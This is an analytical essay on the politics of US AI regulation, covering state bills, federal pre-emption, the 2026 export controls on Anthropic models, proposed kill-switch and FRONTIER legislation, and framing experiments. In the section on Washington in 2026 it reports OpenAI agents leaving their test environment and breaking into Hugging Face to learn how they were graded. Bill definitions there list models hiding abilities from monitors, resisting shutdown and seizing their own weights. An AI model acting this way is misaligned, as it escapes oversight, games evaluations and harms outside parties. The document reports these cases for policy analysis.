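The main actors on both sides of the fight over SB 1047 were Democrats. In other states, AI has only sometimes divided the parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff investigated why in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, using laws passed between 2019 and 2022 and a survey of state legislators.

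Researchers emailed 7,355 legislators as a follow-up to an earlier experiment, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Respondents from both parties agreed on general questions. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about particular uses and the role of government. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Support for formal government regulation was 67% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans.

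The case studies show how such differences affected actual bills.

| Law | Problem as described | Main duty | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Racial bias, then secrecy | Open the tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in video interviews | Applicants do not know that AI is judging them | Tell applicants and get their consent | Both parties in favour |
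| Illinois 2021, AI in hiring | Racial bias | Report applicants' race to the state | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report | Along party lines |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, in schools and policing | Pause new purchases | Some Republicans in favour |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it and which existing policy area it falls into. They call the deliberate choice of a less divisive area "subsystem shopping". For example, supporters of Colorado's facial recognition law avoided the usual argument about crime by combining schools with policing.

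Idaho's case resembles California's. Greg Chaney, the Republican sponsor, first presented his bill on risk scores in bail decisions as a protection against racial bias. When colleagues denied that the bias existed, he argued instead that people should be able to see inside the "black box". As the framing changed, he also weakened the bill by dropping the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill. Risk scores threatened its members' business because they could lead judges to release more people without bail.

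Illinois and Colorado provide better evidence that framing has its own effect. The 2021 Illinois law only required employers to report data and had no enforcement, but some Republicans opposed it once the subject was race. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was much stricter, yet it won Republican votes. But the interests involved also differed. Ten insurance associations spoke against the Colorado insurance law or asked for major changes, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition law.

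The study has other limits. Only about 2% of the legislators replied, none of them from California and all before ChatGPT was released. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so they could not observe frames that caused bills to fail.

### Children, musicians and the Senate vote

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state ones. Companies argue for it mainly on economic grounds. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a start-up with ten employees cannot follow 50 sets of rules as easily as Google can. Supporters also argued that the resulting delays would help China. Following different state laws does add costs, but companies already do so for privacy and insurance, and Congress had no national AI rules to replace the state ones.

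In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband so that it would meet the rules for budget bills.

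Opponents described the ban as a threat to three different things:

- Children: parents and campaigners said it would stop states from acting on harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes while Congress did nothing.
- Artists' livelihoods: in 2024 Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and the music industry feared losing it.
- State authority: 40 attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected to Washington taking away their powers.

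Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, particularly cared about the first two. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics warned that this condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that the ban could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

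The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed. Still, the framing seems to have mattered more here than in Sacramento. Most Republicans did not object to lighter regulation, and warnings about catastrophe would probably not have persuaded many of them. But many already supported protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states. State officials and record companies were also defending their own interests, but they needed arguments that Republican senators could repeat.

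### Pre-emption after the vote

An attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, and on 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel state laws on his own, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, resisted a related effort by the federal communications regulator.

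Trump also asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption law for Congress, but told them to leave state child safety laws alone. He singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. This fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that Republicans are more likely to resist AI rules when the stated problem is discrimination.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would pre-empt state laws on how companies build AI for three years, while still letting states regulate how people use it. In exchange, companies would face a stricter federal version of SB 53. Much of the draft resembles the California law, including the $500 million revenue threshold, the published safety framework and a definition of catastrophe that starts at more than 50 deaths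 or serious injuries. But it would also bring back the independent audits that California had dropped, require them every six months and allow fines of $1 million per violation per day.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports a mixed response to the draft. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed parts of it, while the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling".

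Carson's objection is strongest for dangers that nobody has thought of, because the draft goes further than SB 53 on the dangers that both cover. The line between using and building AI would also be hard to draw. For example, a state law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm regulates how children use them, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general ban on state AI laws, and its members were also considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of the most capable models.

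## Who should control frontier models: Washington in 2026

In June 2026, the federal government took two of the world's most capable AI models out of use for 18 days. Congress had still not passed a general law on AI safety. Officials, members of Congress and the companies spent the rest of the year arguing about who should have the power to stop a model, and on what grounds. Their answers depended on whether they thought the danger was criminals who use AI to break into computers, foreign governments, software that acts against its makers' instructions, or companies that mislead their customers.

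### From Mythos to the task force

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company would not release it to the public. Under a programme called Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to repair their own systems first. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this restraint but warned that policymakers could not count on other developers to copy it.

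The White House drafted an order on such models, and President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead.

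The narrower version that he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review:

1. Officials test how well AI models can hack, using a classified process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
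2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who may use the model next, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied overseeing AI models and called that level of control "government overreach".

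Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company agreed to extra safeguards, and on 30 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026).

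On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe hundreds of OpenAI agents getting onto the internet and breaking into Hugging Face to find out how the test was being graded.

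Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier models. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Calls to slow AI development grew in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how news of a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with a warning of existential risk, spread widely online. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Trump called the issue a "hoax", but on 29 September he hosted the heads of the leading companies at the White House, where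 they signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton oversees the American spy agencies, though he made his career as a lawyer and financial regulator. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among the members. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

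### Was the June order an extraordinary measure?

By the standards of securitisation theory, the June order is a borderline case. The United States has controlled exports of sensitive technology for decades, and its rules have long treated sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department had also imposed controls by private letter before, as when it restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China in August 2022. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order "an escalation in the use of export controls", which suggests greater use of a familiar tool.

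Others thought the order was new. Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) used the same word. Officials acted within about a day, did not publish the letter, and cut off customers worldwide from a product they were already using. Ten days earlier, Trump had promised that reviews under a new scheme would be voluntary. The order did not break that promise, which covered only the scheme, but a company that had read it would hardly have expected a compulsory shutdown.

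The order also fitted the danger poorly. Officials worried that people could get round Fable's guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. An American criminal can do that as easily as a foreign one. But the department was using a law about foreigners, so it ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners. If the company had been able to check users' citizenship, Fable would have stayed available to American citizens in the United States who wanted to misuse it.

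The order was therefore extraordinary in its effects but not in its legal form, much like the airport waiting zones that Tugba Basaran studied.

### The audience for the order

No official gave a speech beforehand to win support for the order. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), by Cai and Haslett of Politico, describes the events leading up to it, based on unnamed officials. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that Fable's guardrails could fail. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked for its opinion. For about 24 hours senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, tried to persuade Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. On Friday they met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to decide what to do.

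Anthropic was thus the first audience, and it was not convinced. The group around Wiles was the audience that mattered, because its members could have the Commerce Department act without asking anyone else. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call an audience with this kind of power the enabling audience. Jassy was probably persuasive because Amazon stood to lose money if people believed its warning. Congress, the public and foreign governments found out afterwards.

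A senior official then publicly blamed the order on how Anthropic had responded to concerns about Fable, as quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. This defined the threat as an irresponsible company as much as a dangerous model. Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" about some security flaws (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5*, Defensemirror, 2026). It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law and denied that Fable was dangerous enough to justify a ban.

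Hostility between the two sides may also have played a part. Anthropic and the Defense Department had been publicly disputing limits on military use of the company's models since February, and Cody presents the order as part of a "double-pronged attack" on the company. But the flaw was probably more than a pretext, because officials lifted the controls in less than three weeks, once Anthropic had added safeguards. Cody adds that the controls were hard to sustain because similarly capable models remained available elsewhere.

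### Four ways to control a model

Trump's officials had used an export law because they had no law made for the purpose. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argued that the government needed options between those two extremes. Members of Congress proposed several such options, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used powers it already had.

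| Proposal | Problem | Who decides | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A developer may be unable to stop a model that disobeys | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model |
| FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Outsiders cannot tell whether the largest developers are managing catastrophic risks | Commerce Department, with licensed auditors | Require audits, and suspend a model for a limited time |
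| Senator John Kennedy's bill (Republican) | AI models may lack an emergency switch | The companies | Shut down their own models |
| FTC inquiry | Companies may have deceived or harmed their customers | The FTC and the courts | Demand documents and testimony, and sue |

The two House bills contain the most detail. The figures below for the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) come from the bill's text, and those for the FRONTIER Act come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by the Office of Rep. Trahan.

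| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop | Those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Companies | Those that earn at least $500 million a year from such models | All developers of such models, with more duties for those that spend at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over three years |
| Serious harm | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
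| When the government can step in | After an incident | When a catastrophe is under way or impending |
| Length of an emergency order | No fixed limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable if officials make a fresh finding |
| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, then to a federal appeals court | A hearing in which the secretary must justify the order, then the federal courts |
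| Largest fine for disobeying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal penalties for wilful violations |

Under the Kill Switch Act, a model does not have to hurt anyone before the government can act. Besides deaths and damage, a "covered incident" can be:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- concealment, when a model hides an ability, an intention or an action from the systems that monitor it;
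- loss of control, when a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk by how a model could contribute to the harm. The model could help people with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons in ways that public sources could not, carry out a cyberattack or a violent crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the Act excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

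The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce. The benefits and the risk would both be hard to estimate. An auditor might have to compare faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic. Auditors paid by developers would also have a reason to overstate the benefits.

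Neither bill fits the events of that summer as well as its supporters suggested. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lieu wrote that the Kill Switch Act dealt with the problems behind both the June shutdown and the OpenAI breach. But the secretary could use the emergency power only after a covered incident had occurred, whereas in June officials feared what people might do with Fable. The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident, and OpenAI's models were being tested when they got out. Because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models had left that environment, but the sponsors could have made this clear in a sentence.

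The OpenAI breach would count as a reportable loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, though an emergency order would require the prospect of far greater harm. Fable would be a doubtful case because similar help was available from other models. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe only by following the bill's own procedure. They could not repeat the June order on those grounds, although they could still claim to be acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. This limit would also conflict with the Homeland Security powers in the Kill Switch Act, so Congress could not pass both bills as drafted.

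Kennedy's bill would leave the decision whether to switch a model off to the people who know it best and can act fastest, but who also lose money when it is off. In June, Anthropic was able to switch Fable off but did not agree that it should.

The FTC defined the problem without referring to catastrophe. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

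American law treats a business practice as deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, and as unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that exaggerated its safeguards could break this law even if nobody died. But the Federal Trade Commission works through investigations and lawsuits, which take months or years, and it cannot switch off a model overnight. Its work is also tied to that of the security agencies, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on Clayton's task force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026).

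### Civilian or security agencies

At an event in Washington on 15 September, Trahan explained the choice of the Commerce Department. She wanted people to be able to watch how officials handle AI safety, and did not want the work "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Under her bill, the large developers would publish their safety frameworks and redacted versions of their audits, and Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order.

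Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, complained in October that the government had not released the framework for its voluntary review. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies for early access. Conner considers the system licensing in all but name. Companies are free to refuse review, but since June they have known what can happen when the government distrusts a model.

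Supporters of the Kill Switch Act answer that control over such models is a matter of national security. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute argued in Lieu's press release that AI could soon run cyberattacks at machine speed and give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons, so the government must have the legal and technical means to turn it off. The security agencies do have advantages, since their staff understand hacking, can use secret intelligence about who is misusing a model, and are used to working nights and weekends. A published test of hacking ability could also teach attackers what to try. Lieu's bill would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that already helps hospitals, banks and power companies protect their computers.

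These are good reasons to give the security agencies a part in testing and in emergencies, but weaker reasons to let them decide in private how much risk everyone else should accept. But a civilian department does not guarantee openness. The unpublished letter in June came from the Commerce Department, which Trahan wanted to put in charge. The procedures in her bill, such as a written finding, a time limit and a hearing, would do more for openness than the choice of department, and Congress could attach them to Homeland Security's powers too. Lieu's bill already provides for reports to Congress and court review, though it exempts what companies tell the government from freedom of information laws.

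Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, welcomed the attention in Congress but warned that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is plainly a cybersecurity problem, but that label does not settle whether the hospital's own technicians should be allowed to use the model, who should pay for repairs, or whether a foreign company deserves the same access as an American one. These are questions about fairness and money, and experts in hacking have no special authority to answer them. Sheldon Krimsky had made a similar complaint about microbiologists and Asilomar.

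Under Trump's June order, for example, officials decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" only by how well it can hack. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would escape the review, as would one that misled its users or put a million people out of work. The focus on hacking is partly defensible, because models had just become better at it and the government knew how to test it. But when officials choose a test because it is available, they can easily come to define danger as whatever it measures.

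### Amodei's plan and the charge of "regulatory capture"

In November Amodei proposed legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of frontier models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

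The June order and the two House bills mostly concern what a model might do to people outside the company, whereas the waiting period defines the problem as one of speed. If each model helps build its successor, people may have no time to find out whether one is safe before the next arrives. Amodei's plan is close to riskification because it proposes a permanent system of precautions rather than emergency powers against an enemy.

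Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a charge that is plausible for regulation in general but fits this plan less well. Established companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new rival cannot, and a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. But this plan's waiting period would apply only to companies that had built a much stronger model, which would give those behind them time to catch up. The power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which the government had shut out of the federal market five months earlier. The effect on smaller companies would depend on the thresholds, and legislators can limit the heaviest duties to companies that spend billions, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Sacks also had his own interests as a technology investor, and he had reportedly helped to delay Trump's order in May.

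### The bills after the midterm elections

Congress made little progress before the elections of 3 November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for passing anything before the elections as "essentially shut". Senators blocked Kennedy's bill on 16 September. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thought the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

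Both parties had internal disagreements. Hashim and Irwin report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch and partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act in October. Many Democrats rejected that bill because it would override state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework calling for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence.

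After the elections, a new Congress would write the next bills, but the same president could still veto them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) saw an appetite for strict regulation among the new members. He pointed out that any bill would still have to get past a president who prefers light regulation. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

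*Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on the *New York Times*, described a different obstacle at the end of November, a fight among committees over which should lead. Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a new Senate committee on AI with the power to summon executives. Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which included an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. By early December neither the Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

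### Incidents or framing

Trump was president both in 2025, when officials were removing rules, and in June 2026, when they shut two models down, so a change of government cannot explain why Washington became more willing to control frontier models. Events explain the timing well. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do between those dates, and the order on voluntary reviews followed less than two months later. The export controls came a day after Jassy's warning.

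Even so, the politics changed more suddenly than the models' capabilities did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, told legislators that the models' hacking skills posed credible risks but followed a long trend and were not an unexpected jump. Steady trends seldom attract attention on their own, and Anthropic drew attention to this one by withholding a product.

The House bills also owe less to the OpenAI breach than they seem to. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, although Lieu's office circulated a news report headed *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had published on 4 June. Both groups already had a proposal and used the breach to argue for it. Lieu used it to argue for an off switch, while Representative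 Erin Houchin used it to argue for disclosure, saying such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Experts disagreed about the breach as well. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while others saw a cybersecurity problem. The first reading supports slowing down until researchers understand the models better, and the second supports building stronger test environments. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, Klonick (2026) rejected the story that AI had gone rogue and blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. All of these accounts have to fit the facts that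 the agents left their test environment and broke into another company's computers, but those facts alone are not enough to decide whether to discipline the developer, repair the software or stop the research.

Trump's conduct is the best evidence that framing mattered. His administration used its legal powers within a day of officials describing the danger as hacking and foreign access. But when Amodei and others described it as a threat to humanity that called for slower development, Trump dismissed it as a hoax and accepted a voluntary accord. The remedies themselves may explain part of the difference, since a slowdown would hurt an industry he wanted to promote, while the June order affected one company that his officials were already quarrelling with.

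The OpenAI case also suggests that incidents alone don't explain when officials act. Officials acted against Fable because of what people might do with it. OpenAI's models had actually broken into a company, but no public record shows that the Commerce Department gave OpenAI a similar order in July. The breach was over by the time OpenAI disclosed it, and one of the two models was not yet on sale, so officials may have seen nothing urgent to stop. They may also have found the breach harder to treat as an export problem, because no foreigner had been involved.

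## Experiments and surveys on whether frames change attention and policy

In Washington in 2026, descriptions of AI changed along with the models, the incidents and the interests at stake, so it is hard to tell how much the descriptions mattered. Experiments can isolate their effect by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. If the groups are large, any difference in their later answers probably comes from the description. The most direct experiments on AI frames test whether warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does.

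### The claim that extinction warnings distract

In 2023, when warnings about catastrophic AI risks were in the news, critics began to say widely that these warnings diverted attention from other problems. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public debate. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Blake Richards and three other researchers proposed that this happens because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't…*, a forum post from late 2023, collects these and other versions of the claim, including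 one from within the industry, by Nick Clegg of Meta.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. For example, critics say such talk does this by increasing hype and investment. But ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, and a boom in AI products could also draw attention to their faults.

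Warnings about extinction from AI could distract from harms such as bias and lost jobs in two ways. People who read the warnings may worry less about these harms, or governments and foundations may spend less time and money on them. An experiment that shows people headlines can test only the first effect, so the second needs different evidence.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research.

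One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Because this question combined several judgements, Hoes and Gilardi later also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

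| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
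| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would be significant | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and three or four of that many would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

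If the warnings distracted people from present harms, the changes for those harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in how significant people thought present harms would be, narrowly missed the 5% threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment's results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

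Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But they rated the two kinds of harm as about equally significant if they happened. Anyone who took that question literally should have rated a catastrophe for humanity as far more significant than a biased decision, so some participants may have been reporting their general level of worry instead.

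The experiments are good evidence against a simple kind of distraction, in which a few alarming headlines make people worry less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read only five headlines on one occasion. Rating scales also let people worry more about every risk at once, whereas ministers have limited time and must choose which risks to address. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

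### Money, staff and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics have continued to claim that institutions are distracted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), published eight months after Hoes and Gilardi's article, says that extinction warnings divert policy attention and funding from harms such as lost jobs.

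The forum post from 2023 is one of the few attempts to check this. Its author works in AI governance and admits to being closer to those who worry about extinction. President Biden's executive order, which came five months after the warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley Park summit dealt with subjects related to extinction.

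The warnings therefore did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for present harms or attention to them. But nobody knows how much the foundations would have given without the warnings, and some may have given more because they thought governments were focusing on the wrong risks. The post also covers less than a year, which is little time for a foundation or ministry to change its priorities.

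Britain's AI institute is a better example for the critics. Bias was among its first subjects for testing, but its specialist staff soon shifted to other dangers. This doesn't prove the critics right, because without the warnings Britain might have had no institute, and so nobody to test frontier models for bias.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested frames on American lawmakers. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also stressed either competition or ethics. One story was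 about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for an online seminar about AI, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control, and expert information raised it by 28%. The ethical and economic frames did equally well. Schiff and Schiff add in their own summary, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), that this was true of both parties.

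These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 13.4 in every 100, and a 28% increase 12.8. The difference between a story and a fact sheet would be less than one office in a hundred, which is why Schiff and Schiff describe the two as equally effective. Part of the increase over the control may have come from giving offices something specific about AI to click on.

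Offices were more responsive in states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in the first result, because the legislatures with the fewest staff, which arguably need help most, were also the least likely to open the material.

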